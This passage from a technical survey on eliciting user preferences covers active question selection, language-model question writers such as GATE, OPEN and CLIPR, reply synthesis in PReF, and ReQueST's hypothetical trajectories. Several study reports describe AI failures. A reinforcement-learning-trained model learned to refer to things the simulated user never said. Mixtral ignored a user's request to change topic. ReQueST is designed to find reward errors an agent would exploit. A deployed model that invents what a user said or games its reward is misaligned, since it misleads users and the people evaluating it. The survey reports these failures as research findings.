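The D-optimal score from the previous section shows how strong the pull is. Suppose the system's uncertainty about each weight is independent and has a variance of 1, β is 1, and every available pair looks like a tie. A pair that differs by one point on two attributes scores 0.41, while a pair that differs by one point on ten attributes scores 1.25, about three times as much.

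The formula assumes that the person answers both pairs equally reliably, because the Bradley–Terry model uses only the final difference in utility. Someone who has to balance ten differences may well lose track of some. If that pushes β below 0.45 for the ten-attribute pair, the simple pair becomes more informative. Expected information gain accounts only for the answering errors included in its model of the person.

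Designers can respond by varying fewer attributes at a time and keeping the others equal. Each answer then covers fewer trade-offs, and designers can't detect interactions between attributes that never vary together. People may also guess at attributes the question leaves out. For example, a user told only that one reply is shorter may assume that it is less thorough.

They can also allow the answer "about equal". One version adds a threshold δ to the Bradley–Terry formula. With $\Delta = \beta(u_w(A) - u_w(B))$,

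$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\delta - \Delta}}, \qquad P(B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\delta + \Delta}}, \qquad P(\text{equal}) = (e^{2\delta} - 1)\,P(A)\,P(B)$$

With δ at 1, the person calls an exact tie "about equal" 46% of the time, and a pair with a lead of 3 only 10% of the time. An "about equal" answer is useful because it places the weights near the dividing line, where a forced choice would be almost random. It is less useful if people also give it to skip questions they find tiring, since the system would then record fatigue as a tie.

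A third option is to use the per-question penalty from Bıyık and colleagues' stopping rule, but make it larger for harder questions. In the example, any penalty above 0.106 per differing attribute makes the system choose the two-attribute pair. The penalty accounts for the effort of answering, while a lower β for complicated pairs accounts for mistakes. A system may need both, because a tedious question can still get a reliable answer.

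### Telling the person what to look at

Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, take the idea of fewer attributes further by asking the person to ignore some. In their setting, a robot arm has already watched a human demonstrate a task. People can't attend to everything while they demonstrate, so someone showing how to carry coffee may keep it well away from the laptop but pay little attention to how close it passes to a person. The demonstrations then mislead the robot about that attribute (robotics researchers call attributes "features").

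An earlier method from the same group sorts the features into well taught, underspecified (they matter, but the demonstrations didn't convey how) and irrelevant. It detects underspecified features from the variance in the demonstrations and uses a language model to filter out irrelevant ones. Merker and colleagues use this sorting to build a new prior that keeps what the demonstrations showed about the well-taught features, is flat for the underspecified ones, and concentrates the weights of irrelevant features near zero. Most of the remaining uncertainty is then about the underspecified features, so choosing questions by information gain produces pairs that differ on them.

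They also change the answer model. In place of one noise parameter, each feature $l$ in each query $i$ has its own attention parameter $\beta_{i,l}$:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\sum_l \beta_{i,l}\, w_l\, (\phi_l(A) - \phi_l(B))}}$$

where $\phi_l$ is an option's score on the feature. If $\beta_{i,l}$ is zero, the feature plays no part in the answer. The robot doesn't estimate these values from the person's behaviour. It sets them itself, then tries to make them true by telling the person which features it is unsure about and asking her to focus on those. Features named in the explanation get a positive value and all others get zero. Without an explanation, every feature gets the same value.

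In the rice example, the user with weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 picks reply A 7% of the time if she considers everything, and 65% of the time if she considers only brevity, with a β of 1. If the system asks her to focus on brevity but she still considers everything, she will very likely pick B, the longer reply, and the system will take this as evidence that she dislikes short replies.

In simulation, Merker and colleagues used two scenes, each with four relevant features and some distractor objects. They left either one or two features underspecified, testing every combination. The new prior improved the reward of the robot's chosen movements by 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten, compared with standard active learning that started from the raw demonstrations. The 30.8% figure in the abstract is the largest gap, from one combination in one scene after four questions.

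The explanations did less well there. With one underspecified feature, performance peaked after a few questions and then declined. An answer about a single feature shows which direction the person prefers, but not how they would trade that feature off against the others. As consistent answers accumulated, the weight on the new feature grew. The length of the weight vector was capped, so the weights on the well-taught features shrank. Performance declined even though the simulated person always obeyed the instruction.

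Twelve people took part in a separate study that used the coffee scene. Each did two tasks in each of four conditions (with and without the new prior, and with and without explanations), answering ten questions per task. Both the prior and the explanations significantly improved how well the robot recovered the reward, and each helped more when combined with the other. Explanations also made the questions easier to answer and lowered the workload people reported.

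But Merker and colleagues told the participants the four objectives, such as keeping the mug upright and staying away from the laptop, and showed them movements that met those objectives, so the participants weren't expressing their own preferences. The robot was also given the correct sorting of features into well-taught and underspecified, so the study didn't test the effect of sorting errors. In the simulations, mistaking a well-taught feature for an underspecified one threw away useful information, which the robot then had to recover by asking questions.

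Participants didn't significantly prefer having explanations when they ranked the four conditions, and their comments suggest why. One was unsure how much to prioritize the named feature over the others, and another liked balancing the features herself. People with their own preferences might be less willing to set most of them aside. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the instruction as features are resolved, so that later questions also cover trade-offs, but they leave open when to do this and whether changing it partway would confuse people.

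## Having a language model write the questions

The questions in the earlier sections all drew on material a designer had prepared, such as a list of attributes or a pool of replies. That material is hard to prepare when the designer can't foresee what a particular user will care about. A language model can write questions without it and follow up on the answers, which the user can give in ordinary sentences. But a prompted language model doesn't compute expected information gain, so its questions can sound sensible without revealing much about the user's preferences.

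### How GATE asks and predicts

Li and colleagues ran generative active task elicitation (GATE) with two prompts. The elicitation prompt contains a description of the task, the conversation so far, and an instruction to write the most informative question possible about something the earlier questions haven't covered. The program adds the person's answer to the transcript and runs the prompt again. After the last question, the model gets a prediction prompt containing the whole transcript, a new case, and an instruction to give the probability that this person would say yes to it. Neither step changes the model's parameters. The transcript is the only record of the person's preferences, and it contains no weights for them.

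Li and colleagues tried three kinds of question. For the user with the two-day-old rice, they might look like this:

| Kind of question | Example |
|---|---|
| Invented example | Here is a two-sentence reply about reheating rice. Would you be happy with it? |
| Yes-or-no question | Do you want a warning even when the risk is small? |
| Open-ended question | What do you look for in an answer about food safety? |

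An answer about an invented example settles one case, and the model has to infer the rest. A yes-or-no question covers many cases at once but can hide the conditions on the answer. An open-ended question takes more effort to answer but can bring up an unlisted attribute. People could answer all three kinds of question at any length. Li and colleagues also tried letting people converse freely with the model, but it repeated itself or strayed from the task.

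### What 388 people's answers showed

Each of the 388 participants used one method on one of three tasks. They spent up to five minutes giving information and then judged every test case for their task. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, wrote the questions and predicted each participant's judgments. In content recommendation, it predicted which of 16 articles the person would want to read. In moral reasoning, it predicted in which of 28 situations the person would find it acceptable to steal a loaf of bread. In email validation, it predicted which of 54 strings the person would accept as well-formed email addresses.

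Some participants wrote a paragraph about their preferences instead of answering questions. For the articles, others labelled examples that the program picked from a pool of 160,000, either at random or to cover 15 topic clusters. The program didn't use information gain to pick them, so the study doesn't compare GATE with the stronger selection rules from decision theory and robotics.

The score is the probability the model gave to the person's actual answer. If the model gives an article a 0.8 chance of a yes, it scores 0.8 when the person says yes and 0.2 when they say no. The main measure adds up, over the five minutes, how much the score improves on asking nothing, so methods that learn quickly do better.

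In the 2023 preprint, Li and colleagues reported that GATE beat written prompts in 6 of 10 settings on the final score and in 7 of 10 on the time-based measure, though three kinds of question in three tasks would make only nine settings. Yes-or-no questions beat prompts in all three tasks, but not significantly in moral reasoning. The version published at ICLR in 2025, also with 388 participants, omits these counts and highlights open-ended questions, which did significantly better than the alternatives in content recommendation and email validation, and about as well as written prompts in moral reasoning.

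The email result is weaker than it sounds, because the model performed slightly worse with people's written prompts than with no information. One person, for example, wrote that addresses should end in .com or .co.uk, then accepted one ending in .edu. Only the invented examples gave a significant improvement over asking nothing. The description of the task also changed, from specifying software in the preprint to finding out what people believe about email addresses in the 2025 version. Content recommendation is closer than the email task to learning how someone trades off several attributes.

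The score also rewards overconfidence. If a person says yes to 70% of some kind of article, a model that always gives the correct probability, 0.7, scores 0.58 on average, while one that always answers 1 scores 0.7. A long transcript could therefore raise the score by making the model's answers more extreme, without making it better at telling liked articles from disliked ones. Li and colleagues also report a measure that depends only on how well the model ranks the yes cases above the no cases. On this measure GATE was still generally ahead, but its gains were smaller, especially for open-ended questions, and statistical significance was harder to establish.

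Participants found responding to invented examples and yes-or-no questions especially easy compared with writing a prompt. Those who wrote prompts also overestimated how much of their preferences they had covered. On a seven-point scale, they rated their coverage of their reading preferences at 5.3 before seeing the test articles and 3.9 afterwards. For the bread scenarios, the rating fell from 5.4 to 4.8. A model can help by asking about cases people haven't considered.

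A language model's questions might also change what people want. To check, Li and colleagues compared the share of people who said yes to each test case after GATE with the share who said yes after writing a prompt. They found no systematic difference, but this test would miss changes in opposite directions that cancel out within a group.

Li and colleagues later had GPT-4o, a newer OpenAI model, make predictions from the same transcripts. Open-ended questions still did significantly better for articles, but they now did worse for email addresses. GPT-4o took stray answers more literally than GPT-4. One person said an address didn't need a full stop after the @ sign, and GPT-4o then predicted they would reject an ordinary address that had one. A question set's score therefore depends partly on which model reads the answers.

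### Adding a posterior to the conversation

Handa, Gal and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models*, combined a language model with the kind of posterior that GATE lacks. Their system, OPEN, has six steps:

1. A language model reads a description of the domain and lists ten features that might matter, in order of importance. For news, one feature is whether an article discusses science.
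2. A Bayesian model gives each feature a weight with a normal prior centred on zero. The prior is widest for the feature at the top of the list and narrows with each rank. Random draws from it, called personas, stand for people the user might be.
3. The Bayesian model considers comparisons between options that have two features each, and picks the one with the highest expected information gain.
4. The language model words the comparison as a question and invents an example to illustrate each option.
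5. After the user's choice, the Bayesian model reweights every persona by its Bradley–Terry probability of making that choice. It then fits a normal distribution to the result and draws new personas.
6. To predict a choice between two real articles, a language model scores both on the ten features, and the Bayesian model averages the personas' predictions.

With ten features there are 45 possible options and 990 pairs of different options, few enough to check them all.

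Handa and colleagues tested OPEN by having participants answer questions for five minutes and then choose one New York Times article from each of 15 pairs. GPT-4 was again the language model. Each condition had between 39 and 48 participants. Comparing the conditions separated the benefit of better questions from the benefit of better predictions.

| Who chose the questions | Who made the predictions | Result |
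|---|---|---|
| Bayesian model | Bayesian model | Best overall |
| Bayesian model | Language model | Worse, so part of the gain came from predicting |
| Language model, comparisons only | Bayesian model | Worse, so part of the gain came from asking |
| Bayesian model, but users saw feature lists instead of a worded question | Bayesian model | Much worse, so the wording mattered too |
| Language model, open-ended questions | Language model | Worse than full OPEN, but far better than comparisons when a language model predicts |

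Open-ended answers seem to contain more information than choices between two options, but OPEN's Bayesian model can't use them as input. Full OPEN performed best because it made better use of less informative answers. A system that converted free text into evidence about weights might do better than either, which Handa and colleagues leave to future work. The error bars in their results chart show one standard error, so with groups of this size, the order of the methods is more reliable than the size of the gaps between them.

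Participants also ranked the ten features. Their rankings predicted their choices less well than OPEN's learned weights did, which fits the earlier evidence about stated weights.

### Fluent questions that reveal little

In Handa and colleagues' study, participants who got open-ended questions noticed some of the questions' faults. Two of them made complaints that the transcripts support: one said that the chatbot kept asking the same question in the same way, and another wrote that it missed much of their input, "as though it had its own 'agenda'".

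Li and colleagues saw a more extreme case with Mixtral, an open-weight model. After a user mentioned post-apocalyptic fiction, Mixtral asked about almost nothing else for more than ten turns. When the user asked to talk about running instead, Mixtral asked whether they had read about running as a way to build resilience, "either in a post-apocalyptic scenario or in real-world emergency preparedness". Each question was grammatical and followed from the previous one, but most of the answers amounted to no. Mixtral's overall scores were comparable to GPT-4's, so an average can hide conversations like this.

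A question can also yield a lot of information about something unimportant. De Lima and Yang (2026), in *On Open-Ended Information Seeking for Information Elicitation Agents*, give the example of a recruiter who could ask whether a candidate would relocate or whether they prefer coffee to tea. Each answer can yield one bit, but only the first helps the recruiter. In an open conversation, the language model has to judge for itself what is worth knowing, and models differ in this judgment.

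De Lima and Yang asked 11 open-weight models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, whether an argument was worth pursuing for a given objective, and recorded the probability that each model would answer yes. They tested 142 arguments with each of 71 objectives, or 10,082 combinations. For most pairs of models, the correlation between their scores was between 0.2 and 0.6. All the models rated an argument about multi-party systems as worth pursuing for a debate on multi-party systems. When the topic was opposing collectivism, two Llama models and a Gemma model scored the same argument at 0.97 or more, while the three Qwen models scored it at about zero.

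These differences added up over a long interview. In a simulation, each model repeatedly chose one of seven views to ask about, four on the current topic and three on others. After 100 choices, the narrowest model had covered 23 topics on average and the broadest 45, compared with 33 for random picks. So someone who picks a model for an elicitation system is also choosing between depth and breadth, probably without knowing it.

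The same simulation helps explain the repetition. De Lima and Yang told the models that repeated information was less valuable and showed them what they had already asked. Some of the larger models then gave lower scores to views that resembled one the respondent had already confirmed. One 14-billion-parameter Qwen model lowered its score from 0.82 to 0.26. Two smaller models showed no drop. The drop largely disappeared in the larger models when the prompt included the history but didn't mention repetition. Showing a model the transcript may therefore not be enough to stop it from repeating itself.

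The models wrote no actual questions in this experiment, and a coin toss decided whether the respondent confirmed a view. The results show what the models favour but don't measure how well they would interview people. The largest commercial models may behave differently.

### Attributes that never come up

OPEN can only ask about the ten features on its list. If a user dislikes jokes and none of the features captures humour, OPEN will not ask about jokes, but its posterior will narrow anyway. Features near the bottom of the list have narrow priors, so questions about them are expected to yield little information. A user with unusual priorities may therefore wait a long time to be asked about what matters most to her.

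One remedy is to look for attributes in the decisions the system will have to make. Hyk and Saisubramanian (2026), in *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making*, do this with a system called CLIPR. If someone asks a household robot for a drink to go with a sandwich, iced tea, water and coffee all satisfy the request, and the right choice depends only on the person's preferences. CLIPR starts with about ten such requests and the possible actions for each, but not the right answers. A language model looks for attributes, such as temperature or sweetness, that differ between the actions and that the conversation hasn't settled. It asks the person about one of them, reads the answer and looks again. It stops when it judges that it has enough information or when it runs out of questions, and then writes a short list of rules, such as "always serve drinks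 cold".

The search misses attributes that don't vary among the examples. If all the drinks in them are cold, temperature never comes up. CLIPR can detect such a gap later because it monitors how often the user rejects its decisions. When accuracy falls unusually far below its past average, CLIPR can ask another question and propose new rules, which it adopts only if they do at least as well as the current ones on the decisions made since the last revision. This helps with attributes that the first conversation missed, but CLIPR has to make some wrong decisions first.

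Hyk and Saisubramanian compared CLIPR with GATE in a study of 30 people, each of whom used both systems. On 14 kitchen scenarios like those in the examples, CLIPR chose correctly 84.0% of the time and GATE 69.5%, a statistically significant difference of about two scenarios per person. On 41 scenarios that changed the setting or left the kitchen, CLIPR chose correctly 87.3% of the time and GATE 85.3%, and the difference wasn't significant. CLIPR could ask for clarification along the way, while GATE relied on its opening questions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of searching for unsettled attributes. All but one participant agreed that CLIPR's rules described their preferences accurately.

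The other remedy is to suggest attributes to the person. Blair, Larson and Law (2024), in *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment*, call their method interactive-reflective dialogue alignment (IRDA). They tested it on the question of what it means to behave respectfully in a simple computer world, where four agents each own an orchard and can pick apples or collect rubbish. The dialogue works as follows:

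1. The system groups more than 1,000 recorded episodes by similarity and shows the person one from each group. The person says whether the agent was respectful, and why.
2. A language model guesses which features the person is relying on, such as whether the agent stays in its own orchard. It then suggests others they could consider, such as whether the agent collects rubbish.
3. The person confirms or corrects the guess, and can reassess the episodes in the light of the suggestions.
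4. The system finds the episode it is least sure how to classify and asks the person to explain that one too.
5. A language model uses everything the person has said to judge new episodes.

The 21 participants in the first study used 12 features between them to explain their judgments. One participant used a single feature and three used seven each. Only one pair used the same set. A fixed list would have had to be long to cover what all of them used.

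IRDA predicted participants' later judgments with a balanced accuracy of 68%, where 50% is chance. A version that used only the explanations from the first step reached 59%. Blair and colleagues take this as evidence that reflection helps, but the full system also had the explanation from the fourth step, so reflection may not account for the whole improvement. Participants judged the test episodes after the dialogue, and the suggestions may have influenced those judgments.

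Small neural networks, each trained on 30 episodes labelled by one person, also averaged 59%. The dialogue was more accurate, but it took 16 minutes on average. Labelling 50 episodes took just under 14, so labelling 30 would take about half as long as the dialogue. A single network trained on everyone's labels did no better than chance, at 48%, which suggests that participants meant different things by "respect".

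### Predicting the average person

A system can score well without learning anything about the user if most people want similar things. It can also infer a type of person from one answer and fill in the rest from a stereotype. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) deliberately uses such patterns and, unusually, reports how well they work without any questions.

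CAPE is a system for users with no history. It learns from other people's complete profiles, which record how much each person cares about every criterion for a task, such as conversational tone or worked examples. One version uses linear regression to predict the user's rating of each criterion from the answers so far. If people who reject a conversational tone mostly want formal definitions, a new user's low rating for tone raises the estimate of how much they want definitions. CAPE then chooses its next question by expected information gain or by uncertainty, whichever worked better on validation data. A language model receives the predicted profile and writes the reply.

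Users in the tests cared about two to four of 15 criteria, and CAPE could ask about five. Five randomly chosen questions would cover only about one criterion that a typical user cared about, so CAPE has to infer most of a user's profile.

The table shows how well the final replies fitted the user. A reply written without any preference information scores 0, and one written with the user's true profile scores 100.

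| Method | Questions | Medicine | Mathematics | Social reasoning | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted language model | 5 | 22.3 | 29.1 | 31.4 | 18.2 |
| Language model trained by reinforcement learning | 5 | 71.4 | 76.2 | 71.3 | 55.2 |
| Average profile for everyone | 0 | 73.2 | 74.3 | 82.1 | 72.4 |
| CAPE | 5 | 77.4 | 80.1 | 87.3 | 78.2 |

The average profile scores 75.5 across the four domains without asking anything. CAPE scores 80.8 after five questions, so the questions add about five points, and most of the score comes from knowing what people generally want. The prompted model scores low mostly because it lacks the other users' profiles. Choosing questions adaptively also contributed less than the correlations did. Choosing them at random, with the same correlations, took one more question to reach the same result.

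An average difference of five points could still matter a lot to the few users with unusual preferences. Inferring preferences from correlations also works worst for these users. Someone who dislikes both a conversational tone and formal definitions can correct CAPE if it asks about both, but it infers preferences on ten of the 15 criteria without asking. Bose and colleagues warn that the correlations could carry social biases, and recommend letting users correct the system's inferences.

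Other studies need a similar check. Li and colleagues measured GATE's gains against predictions made without a transcript, which removes the effect of the model's initial assumptions. A stricter test would predict each person's choices from somebody else's transcript. If those predictions were nearly as accurate as ones made from the person's own transcript, the useful information in the answers would mainly be about the task or people in general.

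### Training a model to ask

A developer can train the language model to ask better questions instead of adding a Bayesian model. STaR-GATE (2024) has a model question simulated users, then trains it on the questions whose answers made a good final reply more likely. Later methods use reinforcement learning over whole conversations.

The model trained by reinforcement learning in the table above shows how this can go wrong. Bose and colleagues rewarded an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 for how well the final reply suited the user. Although it asked five questions, it scored below the average profile in three of the four domains. In mathematics, it asked every user the same questions in the same order. In one medical task, it asked eight users with entirely different preferences the same first three questions, and in each conversation the user answered four of the five questions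 by saying they had no strong preference.

Bose and colleagues attribute this to the reward, which arrives only at the end of the conversation and doesn't show which question helped, so the model settles on a list of questions that does tolerably well on average. CAPE avoids the problem because each profile gives the model the right value for every criterion.

Adapting to the answers isn't enough either. Another trained model, CollabLLM, changed its next question in response to different answers 28–44% of the time, more often than the model trained by reinforcement learning. But it asked only about general topics such as the user's background, and its replies scored only 20–26. The comparison put CollabLLM at a disadvantage, because it had been trained to be a better conversation partner in general and had no preference data. Bose and colleagues were also testing competitors to their own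 system, and they used a small model. Their results show one way training can fail, but they don't show that it has to fail.

Asking questions can even make a model's reply worse. Bose and colleagues cite the PrefDisco benchmark, in which 29% of leading models' attempts to elicit preferences led to a reply that fit the user worse than a generic one.

### Real people and simulated ones

Training and testing a model that asks questions takes thousands of conversations, so researchers often have a language model play the user. The studies differ in how much they depend on these simulated users.

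| Study | Who answered the questions | What predictions had to match |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 388 people | Each person's own judgments of new cases |
| Handa and colleagues | 39–48 people per condition | Each person's choices between 15 pairs of articles |
| Blair and colleagues, study of respect | 21 people | Each person's labels for 20 new episodes |
| Hyk and Saisubramanian, user study | 30 people | Preferences in 55 scenarios, held fixed across methods |
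| Hyk and Saisubramanian, benchmarks | A language model | A written preference profile |
| Bose and colleagues | A language model | A written preference profile, with another model as judge |
| De Lima and Yang | A coin toss | Nothing, since the study only compares models |

A simulated user has a written profile, usually a list of attributes. It doesn't get tired. It also has no preferences outside the profile, so it can't reveal an attribute that the researchers overlooked. Hyk and Saisubramanian explicitly told theirs not to invent attributes.

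Simulated users can also be too agreeable. When Bose and colleagues used one that elaborated on its answers, the model being trained learned to refer to things the user had never said, and the simulated user responded as if it had said them. The researchers then switched to a simulated user that gave brief answers and no extra information. This prevented the problem, but the simulation still left out noisy, inconsistent or changing answers.

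Li and colleagues tested whether simulated people could replace real ones. They had GPT-4 act out short descriptions, such as a surgeon who runs marathons or a follower of Kant's ethics, and repeated their experiments with these personas. Methods that did better with personas generally did better with people in content recommendation and email validation, but not in moral reasoning. Few people decide whether stealing bread is wrong by applying a single ethical theory, so a one-line persona represents them poorly.

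Tests with simulated users can rank two methods correctly and still be wrong about the size of the gap between them. On a kitchen benchmark with a simulated user, CLIPR scored 83.3% and GATE 64.0%. That 19-point lead is larger than the leads of 14.5 and 2 points that Hyk and Saisubramanian found with real people, although the scenarios differed.

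## Generating options that expose a trade-off

The rules for choosing which comparison to ask only score pairs that already exist. If two hypotheses about a person predict the same choice on every pair in the pool, each answer multiplies both probabilities by the same number, so no number of answers can tell the hypotheses apart.

*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with the trolley problem. A train driver can stay on the current track or divert to another one. A consequentialist driver minimises the number of people harmed, while a deontologist refuses to harm anybody by diverting. They act differently only when diverting would harm somebody, but fewer people than staying would. A pool of ordinary journeys may contain no such case, and then the system has to make one up to find out which kind of driver someone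 is.

An assistant's replies can have the same problem. If every cautious reply in the pool is also long, a user's choices can't show whether they value caution or detail. Separating the two requires a reply that is cautious and short, and a language model may be able to write one.

### Writing a pair along the most uncertain direction

PReF, the system of Shenfeld and colleagues that represents a user by her weights on learned base functions, writes its own pairs. After each answer it re-estimates the weights and computes a matrix that records how much the questions so far have revealed in each direction:

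$$H = \sum_s p_s(1-p_s)\, x_s x_s^\top + c\,I$$

The vector $x_s$ is the difference between the two replies' base scores in question $s$, $p_s$ is the predicted probability that the user picks the first reply, and $c$ is the strength of the penalty on large weights. The inverse of $H$ approximates the covariance of the posterior. PReF finds the unit vector $\nu$ along which the posterior variance is largest (the leading eigenvector of $H^{-1}$). It then tries to generate one reply with base scores of $\nu/2$ and another with $-\nu/2$, using methods that steer a language model towards a chosen reward without retraining it.

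Suppose the two base functions happen to measure caution and length. The user has answered eight questions in which one reply was a point more cautious and a point longer than the other, and the predicted probability of choosing it was near one half each time. With $c$ at 1, the variance is 0.2 in the direction where caution and length rise together, and 1.0 in the direction where one rises as the other falls. PReF would therefore aim for one reply that is more cautious and shorter, with scores of 0.35 and −0.35, and another that is less cautious and longer, with scores of −0.35 and 0.35. If the predicted probability is again near one half, the user's answer reduces the larger variance from 1.0 to 0.8.

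This rule resembles D-optimal design but leaves out the factor $p(1-p)$ for the new question, so it can choose a lopsided pair.

PReF also fixes the distance between the two replies. Under the Bradley–Terry model with linear utility, moving them further apart in the same direction always makes the better one easier to pick. Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026), in *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning*, argue that people also struggle to compare options that have little in common. They represent the user's tastes by an ideal point and give A the probability

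$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}, \qquad z = \frac{d_B^2 - d_A^2}{\sigma_0\sqrt{d_A^4 + d_B^4}}$$

where $d_A$ and $d_B$ are the distances from the ideal point to each option and $\sigma_0$ sets the noise. Suppose $\sigma_0$ is 0.5 and the ideal lies one unit from the midpoint, on A's side. If both options are 0.1 units from the midpoint, she picks A 63% of the time. At 1 unit this rises to 88%, and at 10 units it falls back to 63%. Under this model, the system should centre the pair on its current estimate, vary it along the most uncertain direction and keep the distance moderate. Nadagouda and colleagues assume this pattern of errors and don't measure it in people, so the right distance for two written replies remains unknown.

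### The evidence for PReF

Most of the evidence comes from simulated users. In one dataset, GPT-4o played 84 users, each with two traits such as "concise" and "formal", and judged replies to the same 100 prompts in each role. In the other, it played the users of PRISM, and 50 of these simulated users judged each pair of replies.

With fewer than 10 answers from a new user, PReF predicted choices 10–15% better than a single reward model for everyone, by a measure of how well a model ranks preferred replies above rejected ones. A separate reward model for each user needed over 500 comparisons to reach its full performance. Shenfeld and colleagues also compared PReF with variational preference learning, the encoder method of Poddar and colleagues, and with PAL, which scores replies by their distance from a user's ideal point:

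| Method | 5 answers | 10 answers | 20 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| PReF | 77% | 83% | 85% |
| Variational preference learning | 78% | 80% | 80% |
| PAL | 56% | 59% | 61% |

The margins of error are about two points. Shenfeld and colleagues call these figures win rates over unpersonalised replies in one place and prediction scores in another.

A later comparison, *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026), ranked the methods differently. Variational preference learning outperformed the other reward-factorisation methods, including PReF, on three datasets. The comparison took its pairs from users' past interactions and chose the "preferred" reply in each pair by its overlap with a reference text, so it tested PReF's reward model without PReF's own questions.

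When PReF chose questions by uncertainty, it needed 15 answers to reach the accuracy that random questions reached after more than 40. But the simulated users compared pairs of replies prepared in advance, so this result seems to measure the benefit of choosing questions well, not of writing new replies. None of these tests compared a newly written pair with the best pair in a large pool.

Shenfeld and colleagues then recruited 28 volunteers, all graduate students or postdoctoral researchers at Harvard and MIT who worked mainly in science and engineering. Each saw 30 prompts with two replies. PReF chose the first 15 comparisons to learn the person's weights, using base functions trained only on the 84 simulated users. In the last 15, one reply was GPT-4o's default and the other was personalised. The personalised replies won 67% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval from 57.4% to 76.6%.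 Participants could choose neither, which counted as a tie. The results varied widely between people: some chose the personalised reply almost every time, while others were close to indifferent. (The chart of individual results covers 25 people, not 28.)

The 67% comes from a comparison with default GPT-4o, and may not all be due to learning about the individual. Shenfeld and colleagues couldn't fine-tune GPT-4o, so they had it revise each default reply according to random pairs of traits, then picked the revision that best fitted the user's weights. Revising the default reply kept the two versions similar in other respects, but people may like revised replies in general, or the system may have learned traits that most of these volunteers share. A control in which each person also saw replies revised for someone else would separate these explanations.

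Still, a test of finished replies is more useful than another measure of prediction. *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment* (2025) criticises the field, including PReF, for assuming that a more accurate reward model leads to better replies.

The claim that 10 to 20 answers suffice therefore rests mainly on simulation. Going from 10 to 20 answers there added only two points, but each simulated user had just two traits. The human study measured results only after 15 answers, so it doesn't show whether 10 would have been enough or 40 would have helped.

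### Judging behaviour before it happens

People can safely compare two bad replies, but a robot or vehicle may have to behave badly, and risk causing harm, before anyone can judge that behaviour. Reddy and colleagues designed ReQueST (reward query synthesis via trajectory optimisation) so that people can judge imagined behaviour instead.

ReQueST first learns from recorded random behaviour how the environment responds to actions. It uses this model to create sequences of states and actions, and the person labels each step good, neutral or unsafe. Several neural networks learn to predict the labels, and the agent plans its actions using their average prediction. Reddy and colleagues create four kinds of sequence:

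| The sequence maximises | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Disagreement among the networks | Get labels that are likely to change the predictions |
| Predicted reward | Catch bad behaviour that the networks score highly |
| Predicted penalty | Find unsafe states that are rare in ordinary data |
| Difference from sequences already labelled | Cover more of the possible behaviour |

The approach in the second row has no counterpart in PReF. It searches for errors the agent would exploit, even if all the networks agree on the wrong answer.

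To stop the sequences becoming unintelligible, ReQueST maximises

$$J(\tau) + \rho \log p(\tau)$$

where $J$ is one of the four objectives, $p(\tau)$ is the probability of sequence τ under the learned model, and ρ sets how much realism counts. Reddy and colleagues found no single best setting. An intermediate ρ worked best for classifying images of digits, zero worked best in a simple navigation task, and a car-racing game needed sequences that fully obeyed the learned model.

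In the navigation task, the agent trained in one corner of a map and started the test in the opposite corner, next to a trap. ReQueST's agent never entered the trap. Agents whose questions came from behaviour in the training environment had never learned about the trap, and failed 75% of the time. Reddy and colleagues designed this task to favour unrestricted hypotheticals, and all their users were simulated. A fairer baseline drew random sequences from the same learned model. ReQueST still did better than this baseline in the racing game and learned faster in the other two tasks, so there was a benefit from choosing which hypotheticals to ask about, as well as from being able to generate them.

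*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) later used ReQueST to train an agent to collect objects in a three-dimensional world, with all the data from human contractors. The agent behaved unsafely about a tenth as often as one trained by standard reinforcement learning. The original ReQueST learned the environment from random behaviour, which could itself be unsafe, so the new version learned it from safe human demonstrations.

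### Exploring a Pareto front with a person

In engineering and medicine, a system may not know in advance which combinations of attributes are possible. *Multi-attribute Bayesian optimization with interactive preference learning* (Astudillo and Frazier, 2019) gives the example of a cancer patient choosing a treatment by its efficacy, side effects and cost, which a slow simulation must compute for each treatment. Mapping the whole Pareto front would waste simulations on treatments she would never pick, while optimising for one estimate of her utility could miss the treatment she would choose.

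Their method alternates between the two unknowns. The patient compares two treatments that the simulation has already evaluated, and the system updates its posterior over her utility. It then simulates the treatment $x$ with the highest expected improvement:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max\big\{0,\; u(f(x)) - \max_i u(f(x_i))\big\}\Big]$$

Here $f(x)$ denotes the unknown attributes of treatment $x$, the $x_i$ are the treatments evaluated so far, and the average is over uncertainty about both the attributes and her utility. A treatment can score well because it would be excellent for one plausible kind of patient, even if it is mediocre for the average patient. At the end she chooses from the Pareto front of all the simulated treatments, so the system does not need to choose a single set of weights.

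Astudillo and Frazier tested this with simulated people who made no mistakes. Learning preferences helped in most problems, but not in one about where to base ambulances, because a small group of designs suited almost every plausible set of weights. They picked the pairs for comparison at random, so their tests don't show which questions would help most.

Lin, Astudillo and colleagues (2022), in *Preference Exploration for Efficient Bayesian Optimization with Multiple Outcomes*, generate the pairs as well. They show people hypothetical outcomes that the experiments so far suggest are achievable, and choose the pair with the highest *expected utility of the best option*:

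$$\text{EUBO}(y_1, y_2) = \mathbb{E}\big[\max\{u(y_1), u(y_2)\}\big]$$

For replies X and Y in the earlier four-candidate example, EUBO is 7.05, which is 0.75 more than the utility of sending X without asking. That difference is the value of a perfect answer. Lin and colleagues prove that, when answers contain no errors, a pair that maximises EUBO also has the highest value of information. Choosing the pair by EUBO therefore avoids working out the best decision after every possible answer.

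The simulated people answered 75 comparisons about designs with three to nine outcomes and picked the worse option 10% of the time. Using EUBO to choose pairs from plausibly achievable outcomes led to designs at least as good as those from the other methods. When EUBO could choose any combination of values within each outcome's range, too many questions involved impossible combinations, and the estimate of the best design was worse. If no car can be both the lightest and the safest, learning that a person would prefer such a car gives little information about how she would choose between cars that can exist.

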